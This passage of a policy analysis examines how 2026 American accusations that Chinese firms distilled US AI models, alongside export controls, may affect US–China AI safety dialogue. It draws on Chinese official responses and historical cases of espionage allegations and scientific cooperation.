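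McGuire sees three ways to change Beijing's mind. Washington could loosen export controls, wait for an AI disaster that frightens both countries, or apply "maximum pressure", which he favours. That would mean stopping Chinese companies from buying American chips, renting them through cloud services, smuggling them or making their own with American equipment. He writes that China will produce only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026, so tighter controls could stretch the American lead to 18 or 24 months. He argues that China would then fear American AI enough to accept limits on its own AI in return for modest limits on America's, and that it would keep the agreement because superior American models could detect cheating.

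The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* supports talks but opposes any formal constraints. It cites the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union signed and then secretly violated on a huge scale while other countries kept to it. McGuire also considers an agreement impossible to verify at present. He proposes building a large enough lead first, which would depend heavily on technology that doesn't yet exist.

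The main objection is that China won't negotiate limits on these terms. If Chinese strategists believe the Soviet Union weakened itself by making concessions to a rival, they will see the same trap in a demand for limits from a country that is also cutting off their chips. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, has already warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China, according to Jewish World Review. Beijing could respond to maximum pressure by spending more on its own chips and refusing to sign anything until it had caught up. MacCarthy thinks the existing controls are pushing China towards self-sufficiency.

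McGuire's best historical example also fits his plan badly. He points out that Washington and Moscow signed the Hotline Agreement and the Limited Test Ban Treaty in 1963, nine months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and that earlier nuclear negotiations had produced nothing. By his own account, they agreed because both feared catastrophe, so the example is closer to waiting for a disaster than to widening a lead. The plan would be hard to complete in Washington too, because a president with a two-year lead would have to persuade Congress and the AI companies to give some of it up.

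Export controls haven't stopped China from talking. McGuire himself writes that Beijing has long sought a safety dialogue, and it has done so with the controls in force. But attending a meeting is a much smaller concession than accepting limits, so this is weak evidence about whether pressure would produce an agreement.

### Whether theft and export controls are separate causes

The third view depends on export controls and theft accusations being separate issues, but they are often linked in American politics. McGuire argues for tighter controls by describing chip smuggling and "distillation attacks" as parts of one Chinese campaign to steal American AI. Paul Triolo objected to similar language in Anthropic's memo, writing that a strategy that presents Chinese progress as "dependent on illicit extraction" will make technical safety talks harder (Domino Theory).

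Supporters of tighter chip controls also used the Nvidia affair to make their case. In March, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Jim Banks had urged the Commerce Department to suspend or reconsider Nvidia's licences to sell to China. After Jensen Huang confirmed his relationship with Alice Huang, the senators said it made their concerns "even more urgent" and called on Congress to pass the pending chip bills, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access* (2026). Chris MacKenzie, whose organisation lobbies for the bills, said the White House was the remaining hurdle and would now find it "costly" to side with Nvidia. The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of a growing consensus for limits three days later.

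Washington has also begun to apply export controls to models. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the government restricted foreign access to that model and the more capable Mythos, and Anthropic withdrew Fable from public use. The Asia Society attributes the order to fears that foreign adversaries and non-state actors could get around Fable's safeguards. The government later lifted the controls on Fable but kept Mythos restricted to approved American users, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. These controls also make distillation harder, so a Chinese developer has little reason to care whether Washington calls them export policy or protection against theft.

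Export controls also encourage some of the conduct that American officials cite as a reason for more controls. Smuggling exists only because of the controls, and a shortage of chips makes distillation more attractive, as the former Alibaba engineer told Reuters.

The order of events is weak evidence that chips matter more to China than theft accusations. In Geneva, China protested about restrictions before distillation had become a public dispute, so talks can go badly without theft accusations. In May 2026, the two countries agreed to start a dialogue despite the White House memo on distillation, and after Washington had decided to allow some H200 sales. But these are only two cases, under different presidents, and the May agreement grew out of trade negotiations in which both sides wanted other things.

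Even if China objects only to the controls, the accusations still harm the talks when they help to get those controls passed. The senators who campaigned for the chip bills in November used the spying allegations as their argument. A clearer test of which affects the talks more would require Washington to punish a company for distillation while leaving the chip rules alone, or to tighten the chip rules without mentioning theft or spying.

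## How Chinese officials and scholars read the accusations

Chinese officials and scholars mostly see the theft accusations as part of a wider American effort to hold back China's technology, but few conclude that Beijing should refuse to discuss AI safety. Even the commerce ministry, which made the sharpest threats, offered talks in the same statements.

### Official replies in April, July and September

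The Chinese government replied to three rounds of accusations in 2026: the White House memo in April, the charge against Moonshot in July and the three agencies' advisory in September.

| Date | Speaker | Description of the charge | Request or threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 April | Foreign ministry | "Groundless", and a deliberate attack on China's AI industry | More scientific exchange and an end to containment |
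| 23 July | Foreign ministry | An attempt to make technology and trade political | None |
| 27 July | Commerce ministry | A smear with no evidence or legal basis | More dialogue on AI, but "all measures necessary" if Washington did substantial harm |
| 9 September | Foreign ministry | "Unfounded" | Closer cooperation on AI |
| 9 September | Commerce ministry | Baseless, and a cover for monopoly | Talks as equals, but countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies |

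In April, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun addressed the accusations in only three sentences, according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on April 24, 2026* (2026). The Chinese embassy in Washington added that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights", according to Aaj News' *White House accuses China of industrial-scale theft of AI technology*. Embassy spokesman Liu Pengyu told the Financial Times that China promotes scientific progress through "cooperation and healthy competition", Financial News (2026) reported.

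The July charge was more serious, because it named a company and came with a threat of sanctions, but the foreign ministry's reply was milder. Lin Jian, another spokesman, credited China's progress to self-reliance and a willingness to share, and said that politicising technology would only disrupt AI development worldwide, according to National Business Daily's *白宫高官指责月之暗面复制美国大模型* (2026). The next day, reporters asked him whether Xi and Trump would discuss AI, and whether a Chinese vice foreign minister had visited the United States partly to arrange a working group for the AI dialogue. Lin confirmed neither, but said twice that China was ready to carry out the two leaders' agreement on AI, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *2026年7月24日外交部发言人林剑主持例行记者会* (2026).

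Chinese embassy spokesman Liu Chang called the charge against Moonshot "entirely unfounded" and told American critics to "stop smearing and discrediting" China's achievements, according to TVB News' *Chinese embassy refutes US claim Moonshot steals from Anthropic model* (2026).

The commerce ministry added a threat in a statement on 27 July, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026). The centre pointed out that the ministry rejected the idea that Chinese companies had distilled American models, but also called distillation widespread in both countries. The two positions are compatible if the denial is read narrowly, because the ministry denied that Chinese companies rely on distillation or steal intellectual property but did not say that they never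 distil.

The ministry also argued that Chinese models appear too soon after American ones to depend on them. The timing partly supports this argument in Moonshot's case. The company released Kimi K3 on 16 July, 37 days after Anthropic released Fable 5, and Fable was off the market for part of that time. Nobody could build a frontier model from scratch on Fable's answers that quickly. But a developer might have time to add several thousand of those answers at the end of training to improve particular skills.

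On 9 September the foreign ministry's Mao Ning said she had not read the reports about the advisory, but she urged Washington to refrain from "unfounded accusations" and called for closer cooperation (Global Times, *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China*, 2026). The commerce ministry gave a much longer reply the same day (Xinhua, *商务部回应美发布中国人工智能企业对美蒸馏活动相关网络安全公告*, 2026).

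The two ministries' replies are closer than they may appear, because the commerce ministry paired its threat of countermeasures with an offer of talks. It noted that the two presidents had agreed to a government dialogue on AI and said China was willing to hold "constructive and professional" discussions. It threatened countermeasures only if Washington used distillation as a reason to act against Chinese companies. The headline of Chen and Li's report in Global Times, a state newspaper, mentions the countermeasures but not the offer. The ministries' tones differ partly because their jobs do. The commerce ministry runs China's export controls, so it can carry out a trade threat, while the foreign ministry had a state visit to prepare.

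### The arguments behind the denials

Officials mostly asserted that the accusations lacked evidence, whereas state media tried to disprove them. In May, Science and Technology Daily's *U.S. 'Distillation' Hype on China's AI Is Absurd* (2026) defended DeepSeek's R1 model by citing the company's paper in *Nature*. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer who reviewed the *Nature* paper, had judged DeepSeek's reasoning methods good enough that the company didn't need to rely on OpenAI's systems. However, a reviewer who judges that a method would work without distillation still can't check everything used to train the model.

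The newspaper also reported that a Claude model sometimes named DeepSeek when researchers asked it in Chinese who had made it. That is weak evidence that Anthropic distilled DeepSeek, because public training text contains answers from many chatbots. For the same reason, a Chinese model calling itself Claude would be equally weak evidence that its developer distilled Claude.

China's foreign and commerce ministries did not answer the most specific allegations. Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, observes that the foreign ministry did not dispute any allegation against a particular company, the account of how developers routed their requests, or the claim that teams shared subscriptions bought in bulk. The commerce ministry's longer reply did not address these points either, but it came closest when it accused some American AI companies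 of abusing their market position by writing broad geographical restrictions into their user agreements. If those terms are as unfair as the ministry believes, a Chinese developer who uses a proxy to get around them has done little wrong. The ministry did not make this argument outright, but it did not deny that developers use proxies.

Officials and scholars also accuse Washington of a double standard. In September the commerce ministry said that American companies' own reports disclose extensive distillation of Chinese models. Fudan University's analysis of the distillation dispute cites Composer 2, a coding model from the American company Anysphere. Anysphere published a report on how it had trained the model, and didn't admit that it had started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 until developers found an internal label. This was embarrassing, but starting from another model's weights isn't distillation.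 Moonshot had also published the weights of K2.5, whereas Anthropic bars Chinese companies from using Claude at all.

The Fudan analysts' charge of hypocrisy is stronger when they discuss Anthropic's own conduct. In 2025 the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle with authors who accused it of downloading millions of pirated books. The double-standard argument works against anyone who calls distillation itself theft, but it is a weak response to a complaint about the use of false accounts.

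The commerce ministry's broadest claim is that Washington wants a monopoly over computing power and data. In its view, the security agencies used state power to protect a few companies' profits at the expense of poorer countries that would benefit from distillation. The Fudan analysts also see a commercial motive, because American companies spend billions of dollars to train a frontier model and that investment becomes a burden if a rival can get similar abilities cheaply. In July, White House adviser David Sacks had accused the American labs of a similar motive.

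### Claude Code and other retaliation

China's best-known move against an American AI product came before the charge against Moonshot, so it can't have been a reply. At the start of July, security researchers alleged that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, contained hidden code for recognising Chinese users. According to The Next Web (2026), the tool had compared users' proxy settings and time zones with two hidden lists since April. One list reportedly included the networks of Chinese companies and AI labs, including Alibaba and Moonshot. If the tool found a match, it covertly marked the user by changing the date format and one punctuation mark in the standing instructions it gave the model.

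Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude Code for work from 10 July and told them to switch to another tool, Qoder, according to Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba bans Anthropic's Claude Code after an alleged hidden China-detection backdoor*. Shen (2026) reported in *Alibaba bans staff from using Claude Code over Anthropic spyware concerns* that Alibaba acted after discovering hidden tracking in Claude Code.

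On 8 July the National Vulnerability Database, which has ties to China's industry ministry, warned that a "security backdoor" in Claude Code could send users' locations and identifying details to Anthropic without their consent (ChinaTechNews, *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool*, 2026). Anthropic answered that it had never authorised users in China to use the tool (Chow, *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks*, 2026).

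The database advised users to uninstall the tool or upgrade to a version without the suspect code. This looks more like an ordinary security notice than retaliation, because a government that mainly wanted to punish Anthropic would be unlikely to recommend an upgrade. The advice also implied that people in China were using the tool even though Anthropic forbids it. That supports the American complaint about unauthorised access, although programming with Claude Code is not the same as distilling it.

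The episode is probably connected to the distillation dispute. Anthropic had complained in February that Chinese developers used false accounts, and a hidden check for Chinese networks is an obvious way to catch them. Chinese users could reasonably see the same check as spying. But their grievance was about the check itself, which Anthropic could have added without accusing anyone in public.

According to a reading list from the Hoover Institution (2026), the Financial Times reported on 21 July, the day before the charge against Moonshot, that Beijing was asking companies how to stop the West acquiring advanced Chinese technologies and start-ups. Concern about takeovers of start-ups has little to do with distillation.

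Restricting foreign use of Chinese models would also weaken one of the commerce ministry's best arguments. In July the ministry cited nearly 200 American start-ups that had urged Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese open-source models. In September it still described China's models as open to companies everywhere, including American ones.

### Scholars on American motives and on dialogue

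Lu Chuanying, a specialist in cyberspace governance at Tongji University, told People's Daily Online (2026) in June that US lobbying groups were running "organized smear campaigns" to push Washington towards sanctions and protect American companies' market share. He was commenting on an influencer campaign by the organisation Build American AI, which portrayed Chinese AI as a threat to security, privacy, jobs and young people. His explanation suits a marketing campaign better than an advisory from three security agencies, and his quoted remarks don't mention distillation.

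In the same article, Li Yan of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a foreign-policy think tank, said that some Americans stretch the idea of national security to justify containing China and to rally allies. Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law said that abuse of the concept of security had "severely undermined mutual trust in technology cooperation". But Zhang blamed military confrontation in cyberspace and competition over critical information infrastructure for the difficulty of working together on security standards and risk assessment. The article lists Anthropic's accusation among the American attacks, but Zhang doesn't single it out.

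Cai Cuihong of Fudan University has a similar worry about safety proposals. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Cai wrote in May that "AI security" should not become "an all-purpose justification" for restricting open-source models, scientific exchange and the movement of researchers. Cai wants the two countries to share incident reports and methods for testing models, but says China would not accept a passive role in a risk-assessment system that Washington alone had defined.

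The Fudan analysis of distillation draws the most direct link between the theft charge and distrust of safety work when it complains about the Frontier Model Forum's new role. But it doesn't call for an end to talks. Five days later, the same Fudan centre published *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), which welcomed the summit for dealing with AI more pragmatically.

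Chen and Li also quote unnamed experts who warn that mistrust could damage safety testing, and who cite Anthropic's reported refusal to submit its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute before release. British officials blamed that refusal on American protectionism, not Chinese theft. None of these scholars and experts argues that China should reject a particular safety proposal because Americans accuse it of stealing.

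Several prominent figures have pressed for dialogue, though some spoke too early to show how they viewed the accusations. At Davos in January 2026, a month before Anthropic's complaint, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for reviving government talks. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February, two months before the White House memo.

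Statements from May are better evidence. Before Trump's visit to Beijing, the Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, proposed a "race to the top" on safety. On 13 May, Li Yan's think tank published an essay warning that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. The essay also argued that only China and the United States could lead the world towards effective governance. Li's complaint about American motives came six weeks later, along with a call for more exchanges. In June, Chen Qi of Tsinghua University suggested that the two countries start in "non-sensitive areas" and build trust from there.

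It is hard to find a Chinese official or scholar who fully agrees with the American charge, but the Fudan analysts concede part of it. They accept that distillation can be a shortcut in training, although they think it can't replace original work on a model's design. They also expect American measures against distillation to cause a sudden rise in costs late in training and a shortage of good synthetic data (training examples written by other models). That would not happen if distillation were unimportant. These concessions fit the agencies' claim that Chinese developers used answers from American models to teach their own models particular skills, but not the stronger claim that distillation is the core of the Chinese companies' strategy. The analysts do not concede anything about the alleged use of false identities.

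### Theft claims and export controls

Most of these writers treat the theft claims and export controls as parts of the same problem. The Fudan analysts call the campaign against distillation a "new round of technology controls" and expect later controls to target models and algorithms directly. Science and Technology Daily compares the campaign to earlier restrictions on Chinese technology. Liu Wei of Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications told Chen and Li that Washington was trying to manufacture grounds for more sanctions.

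The commerce ministry makes the same complaint about measures unrelated to distillation. In July, after the US government added names to a list of Chinese research institutions, the ministry responded by accusing Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security" and harming scientific exchange, according to *MOFCOM Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Department of War*.

Chinese officials distinguish accusations from penalties when they decide how to respond. The commerce ministry responded to the accusations with statements and threatened countermeasures only if the US took action. Chinese regulators also distinguished distillation from actual theft at the July meeting in Chengdu that Reuters described.

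### What public statements can show

Public denials are weak evidence of what Chinese officials believe. In September the embassy spokesman Liu Chang called the "hyping" of distillation a "deliberate attack on China's development and progress in the AI industry", according to Sputnik's *China Rejects US Accusations Regarding AI, Calls It Deliberate Attack* (2026). The foreign ministry had used nearly the same words in April about a different document. Mao rejected the advisory without having read the reports about it.

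A simple calculation shows why such denials carry so little information. Suppose an observer thinks the charge is as likely to be true as false. Suppose also that officials would deny a false charge 99 per cent of the time and a true one 95 per cent of the time. After a denial, the probability that the charge is false is

0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.95) ≈ 51 per cent,

which is hardly more than before. If officials failed to deny it, the probability that it was true would be

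0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.01) ≈ 83 per cent.

The percentages are invented, but they explain why a small concession from Fudan deserves more weight than another denial from the embassy.

Scholars' silence is also weak evidence that they reject the American charge, because a Chinese academic who believed it would have little reason to say so in print, and state media would have little reason to quote it. Much of this commentary also appears in English for foreign readers. The commerce ministry's offer of talks in September is more informative, because Xinhua published it in Chinese alongside accusations of American hegemony, where the offer could have looked weak to readers at home.

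Private conversations are less scripted. In an early May account in Geopolitechs, a participant in several unofficial dialogues writes that Chinese analysts distrusted American safety proposals because of zero-sum rivalry, limits on chips and computing power, and doubt that a later American government would keep its promises. Some Chinese experts feared that joint model testing could let Americans gather intelligence on Chinese companies. The participant doesn't list theft accusations among the obstacles, although the White House had issued its memo two weeks earlier. But this is one person's account, and it predates the threat of sanctions against Moonshot.

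## How spying allegations affected earlier scientific cooperation

Earlier disputes over spying, whose outcomes are on record, are a better guide than Chinese officials' public statements to whether the theft accusations will stop those officials from cooperating. In 1999, allegations of Chinese espionage ended an exchange between American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories. From 2018, a US Justice Department campaign against Chinese economic espionage coincided with a decline in joint research. But the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated arms control for decades, even though the Soviets had spied on the American nuclear programme from the start.

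### The nuclear weapons laboratories

In July 1978 a Chinese delegation visited Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the first atomic bomb. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Siegfried Hecker (2026) recounts how such visits grew into a formal programme. He directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and helped set up the programme, so he has a stake in defending it.

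Both countries used the visits to learn about each other. Five Americans toured Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site, in 1990, and their hosts knew that only two of them were full weapons scientists. The other three had links to American intelligence. What American visitors learned about the geology and depth of the test tunnels later helped the United States estimate the power of Chinese weapons, according to *A Brief History of U.S.-China Nuclear Diplomacy*, published by AFSA, the American diplomats' association. Hecker thinks the Chinese scientists mainly wanted to find out how American laboratories did research.

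Hecker's own aim was to keep nuclear material out of the wrong hands. After the Soviet Union collapsed, American scientists helped Russia guard its bomb material, and he wanted to know whether China had a similar problem. In 1994 he found that security at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, a civilian centre in Beijing, was "lax or non-existent". He and his colleagues also concluded that the safety of Chinese warheads depended on careful handling rather than on their design. The warheads apparently lacked "one-point safety", a design feature that prevents an accidental detonation at any single point in the conventional explosive from setting off a significant nuclear explosion.

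The State Department approved a formal exchange in July 1994, and joint projects began in 1997. The most important was a week-long demonstration at the Beijing institute in June 1998. It showed Chinese officials and nuclear managers how to combine separate technologies into one system for guarding and tracking nuclear material.

Fear of spying had limited the programme from the beginning. Six American agencies supervised it, and the State Department restricted it to nonproliferation and the protection of nuclear material. Hecker had also wanted joint basic research, which he considers the best place to start building trust. Without it, the Los Alamos scientists lost their close ties with China's weapons scientists several years before any public accusation.

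The accusation began in 1995, when a Chinese informant gave the CIA evidence that China had details of the W88, an advanced American warhead. In late 1998, a House committee led by Representative Christopher Cox expanded its investigation into the loss of satellite and missile technology to include the accusation. The committee reported in May 1999 that China had stolen classified information on the W88 and six other warheads, according to *China*, a Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress.

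The committee also attacked the exchange, alleging that managers from China's weapons academy had visited American laboratories "to acquire information and collect intelligence" (quoted in Di Capua, 1999). Di Capua, who worked at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, disputed this in *The Cox Report and the US-China Arms Control Technical Exchange Program*, writing that elaborate controls had governed the meetings from the start.

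An expert panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah concluded more cautiously that China had obtained classified warhead information through espionage, but had probably used it to inform its own designs rather than to copy American ones. The panel also asked for an assessment of what laboratory contacts contributed to safety and nonproliferation, but Hecker says Congress ignored this advice. The general charge of espionage was therefore right, but nobody has proved that the secrets came from Los Alamos, let alone that they leaked through the exchange.

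In March 1999 Los Alamos fired Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born scientist whom the FBI suspected of spying. Prosecutors later charged him with moving restricted data to an easily accessible computer, but not with espionage. They persuaded a judge to hold him in solitary confinement without bail. Lee pleaded guilty to one count, and the judge apologised to him. Hecker doesn't regard Lee as innocent, and calls his security violations "egregious".

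American agencies and members of Congress then discouraged contact with Chinese laboratories, but it was the Chinese government that cut off all contact with the US Energy Department's laboratories. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, however, kept working with China on civilian reactors, and China's weapons scientists continued to meet American academics.

### Why the exchange didn't restart

By late 2003 relations had improved, and Linton Brooks, who ran the US nuclear weapons agency, wrote to propose that the laboratories resume their work. General Qian Shaojun, who was in charge of China's nuclear weapons research, required the Americans to state in writing that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Brooks could get Bush administration officials to accept "legal" but not "mutually beneficial", because the Cox Report had convinced them that the exchange could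 not have helped the United States.

Hu Side, a former head of China's weapons academy, told Hecker why Qian would not give way. Chinese media had widely reported the Cox allegations, and much of the public believed them. Scientists whom China had honoured for building its bomb found that even their relatives and friends thought they had copied it. Qian and Hu were among those personally hurt. Chinese AI researchers who take pride in their models could react the same way to the claim that their companies owe their success mainly to distillation.

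Work with civilian institutes recovered much sooner. In May 2005, six years after the Cox Report, Los Alamos led another demonstration at the Beijing institute. Before the 2008 Olympics, American laboratories helped Chinese agencies improve physical security at 11 facilities that held radioactive material. In 2011 the two governments agreed to create a nuclear security training centre near Beijing, and it opened in 2016. Hecker believes China's weapons sites also benefited, through the civilian institute, but the Americans no longer had the direct contact needed to check.

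The weapons laboratories never resumed their exchange. Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014) reported that the physicist Hui Zhang was still arguing that they should, starting with less sensitive work. University researchers took over part of the work. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes a Stanford programme that worked with Chinese nuclear experts on the risks of terrorism between 2014 and 2020. China's weapons academy had also been cooperating with Russian weapons institutes since the early 1990s, mostly on science relevant to weapons rather than on safety. China's scientists therefore still had foreign partners after the break with the Americans, but the United States lost one of its few views of their work.

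Factors other than spying have also damaged nuclear cooperation since. When the US government tightened its policy on civilian nuclear trade in 2018, it also feared that China would use American reactor technology in submarines, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2026). The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington non-profit, blames strategic competition for derailing official work on nuclear security. NTI reported that its experts still met Chinese colleagues at the Beijing centre in July 2026.

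### The China Initiative

The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in 2018 to stop economic espionage, but it often pursued university scientists who had failed to disclose Chinese ties on grant applications. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2023) reports that by 2022 the initiative had openly investigated about 150 academics and charged about two dozen. In the best-known case, officers arrested the MIT engineer Gang Chen in January 2021, and prosecutors dropped all charges a year later. In *The China Initiative must end* (2022), Thorp, the editor of the *Science* journals, wrote that investigators had found very little evidence, if any, of trade secrets reaching China. The department ended the programme in February 2022, though it continued some of the work under other names.

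Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Seventy-two per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers, 65 per cent worried about collaborating with China, and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the United States. Among those who had held federal grants, 45 per cent wanted to avoid applying for more. The sample was not random, and frightened scientists had more reason to respond, so the true figures are probably lower, but two similar surveys gave consistent results.

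Asked why they felt unsafe, 67 per cent of the survey's respondents pointed to government investigations of Chinese-origin researchers and 65 per cent to anti-Asian hate and violence. Only 38 per cent chose American officials' frequent attacks on the Chinese government or its policies. Investigations seem to have frightened these scientists much more than speeches did, although hostile speeches may also encourage investigations and violence.

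Xie and colleagues tracked how many scientists left by using the institutions named on more than 200 million papers. Departures of China-born scientists rose by 75 per cent after the Initiative began, and two-thirds of those who left went to China, according to a summary by SCCEI, a Stanford research centre on China's economy. But the number returning to China had been growing for years. Among junior researchers, it was four to five times the 2005–2010 level by 2018 and reached five to six times that level by 2021 in most fields. The Initiative probably sped up an existing trend, and most Chinese-origin scientists stayed. One who left, Song-Chun Zhu, had directed an AI centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, and now heads an AI institute at Peking University.

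Joint publication also fell. *Changes in co-publication patterns* (2022) compares China's joint papers with the United States to those with the European Union. Papers with the United States fell more, and the decline began in 2019, before the pandemic. According to *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, from the Australian security think tank ASPI, joint research on critical technologies peaked the same year, although the United States remained China's largest research partner.

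### Separating investigations from the pandemic and visas

In 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, began a parallel campaign, asking universities to investigate undisclosed foreign support. By July 2021 the disclosed cases involved 214 scientists, 90 per cent of whom were investigated over ties to China. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024), the most careful measurement of the campaign's effects, compared 35,140 American life scientists who had published with colleagues in China to 78,086 who had published only with colleagues in other foreign countries.

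They used a method called difference-in-differences, which measures how much more one group changed than the other. Scientists with Chinese co-authors averaged 383.8 citations for each year's papers in 2015–2018 and 147.4 in 2019–2021. For the comparison group the averages were 114.0 and 47.9. Both fell sharply because newer papers had had less time to collect citations. The extra decline for scientists with Chinese co-authors was

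1 − (147.4 ÷ 383.8) ÷ (47.9 ÷ 114.0) ≈ 9 per cent.

After adjusting for differences between the scientists, Jia and colleagues estimated that citations fell by 10.5 per cent. The number of medical papers fell by only about 2 per cent.

This design removes any effect of the pandemic that was the same for both groups. But China closed its borders for longer than most countries, so the pandemic may have hurt scientists with Chinese collaborators more. Jia and colleagues respond that the gap opened in 2019 and was larger in fields that relied more on NIH money and on Chinese co-authors. The timing doesn't settle the question, because a paper from 2019 would have collected many of its citations during the pandemic. The pattern across fields is stronger evidence, because there is no obvious reason the pandemic would have had a larger effect in fields that relied more on NIH money.

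They also interviewed 12 scientists, most of whom were reluctant to start or continue projects with Chinese institutions. Even those who were not under investigation feared that a reporting mistake could lead to one. The measured decline was no larger at universities with publicly known investigations than elsewhere, which suggests that the fear spread well beyond the people under investigation.

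The effect of spying allegations is harder to separate from that of visa rules when studying students than when studying established researchers. Washington shortened visas for some Chinese graduate students in 2018, and in 2020 it barred others with links to China's military research. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) found that ethnically Chinese students became 15 per cent less likely to enter American doctoral programmes. It also found that productivity fell by 8–11 per cent among ethnically Chinese researchers already in the United States, whom the new student visa rules affected less directly. The paper concluded that formal policy changes alone could not explain these patterns, and that perceived hostility also deterred people.

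The Initiative also harmed research in China. *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Co-Authors?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2024) found that it lowered the average quality of the publications and co-authors of Chinese researchers who had worked with Americans. China has since broadened its definition of spying in a revised counter-espionage law of July 2023, Scientific American reported. The law came too late to explain the decline up to 2021, but it gives scientists in both countries a reason to stay cautious.

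Some of this caution exists even where no rule requires it. VoxChina's *Geopolitics in the Evaluation of International Scientific Collaboration* reports that scientists rated proposed projects lower when the partner was in China, even if the work was unclassified and outside export controls. Reviewers could resist a joint AI safety project in the same way before any lawyer or official looks at it.

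### Cooperation with the Soviet Union

Washington had far better proof of Soviet spying than it has of most Chinese AI theft. In June 1953, the United States executed Julius and Ethel Rosenberg for conspiring to pass atomic secrets to Moscow. Less than six months later, President Eisenhower proposed sharing peaceful nuclear technology under strict rules. Hecker writes that the Soviet Union suspected his motives at first but soon joined in. Conferences in Geneva in 1955 and 1958 brought together thousands of scientists.

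The pattern continued in the 1980s. In May 1985 the FBI arrested John Walker, a retired naval officer who had sold American codes to the Soviet Union for over 15 years. President Reagan met the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, that November, and in 1987 they signed a treaty eliminating a class of missiles. The next year each country let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site.

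Technical experts protected secrets by agreeing on limits in advance. In the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab*, an American weapons expert recalls a week-long meeting at the United Nations with specialists from the other nuclear powers, including the Soviet Union. Each expert was careful to follow his own country's classification rules, which turned out to differ.

In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, examines when a country will help a rival make its nuclear weapons safer. One of his examples is the permissive action link, a coded lock that prevents anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The United States wanted Soviet weapons to have such locks because an unauthorised Soviet launch would have threatened Americans too. In the early 1960s, American officials told the Soviets the basic idea,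 which Soviet engineers could develop themselves.

Ding argues that this kind of help is easiest when the technology is simple enough to pass on as a general idea. More complex safety technology requires engineers to work together, because much of what they know comes from practice and isn't written down. Working together can expose weapon designs, so governments allow it only when the two scientific communities have built up enough trust. A country may therefore refuse to help a rival, even when helping would make both safer, because their scientists don't know each other well enough.

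The Chinese case supports only part of this argument. During a visit to Lop Nur in the early 1980s, Chinese specialists asked Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, for help with the same coded locks. The Energy Department refused, saying the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty forbade it. The idea was no more complicated than when Americans had described it to Moscow, so complexity alone can't explain the refusal. By 1994, Hecker and his colleagues suspected that Russia had helped China instead. RAND concludes that experts need to build a record of contact before a crisis makes their help urgent.

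The closest comparison with the Chinese laboratory exchange is US cooperation with Russia in the 1990s, because many of the same American laboratories did similar work in the same decade. In February 1994 the FBI arrested Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who had spied for Moscow, yet cooperation on securing Russian nuclear material grew rapidly. *The Lessons of U.S.-Russian Materials Security Cooperation* (2011) argues that such work succeeds when officials set the goals and find the money while scientists build trust and oversee the details. Washington also feared that Russia might lose control of its bomb material. Ames had no connection to the laboratories, whereas the Cox committee described the Chinese exchange itself as a means of spying.

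### What made the difference

| | US–China laboratory exchange | China Initiative | US–Soviet and US–Russian work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom Americans accused | China's weapons academy and a Los Alamos scientist | Mostly university scientists of Chinese origin | Soviet or Russian intelligence and its American agents |
| Prosecutions | One, for mishandling data | About two dozen academics | Several, for espionage, but generally not of participants in the talks |
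| Leaders' support | Some senior officials, against strong opposition in Congress | Little for joint research | Usually strong |
| Know-how that cooperation required | Moderate, for guarding and tracking material | High, since joint research means working together | Low for treaties, higher for work inside Russian sites |
| Outcome | Weapons work ended; civilian work resumed | Joint work shrank but continued | Cooperation survived, with interruptions |

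Three cases are too few to isolate the effect of any one factor, but they suggest that countries can cooperate despite known spying, and that accusations do the most damage when they target the people or the channel that cooperation depends on. The 2026 accusations against Chinese AI developers mostly concern commercial accounts, and American officials have not described the safety dialogues as a cover for distillation. If they did, or if they prosecuted scientists who took part in the dialogues, the situation would resemble the 1999 case much more closely.

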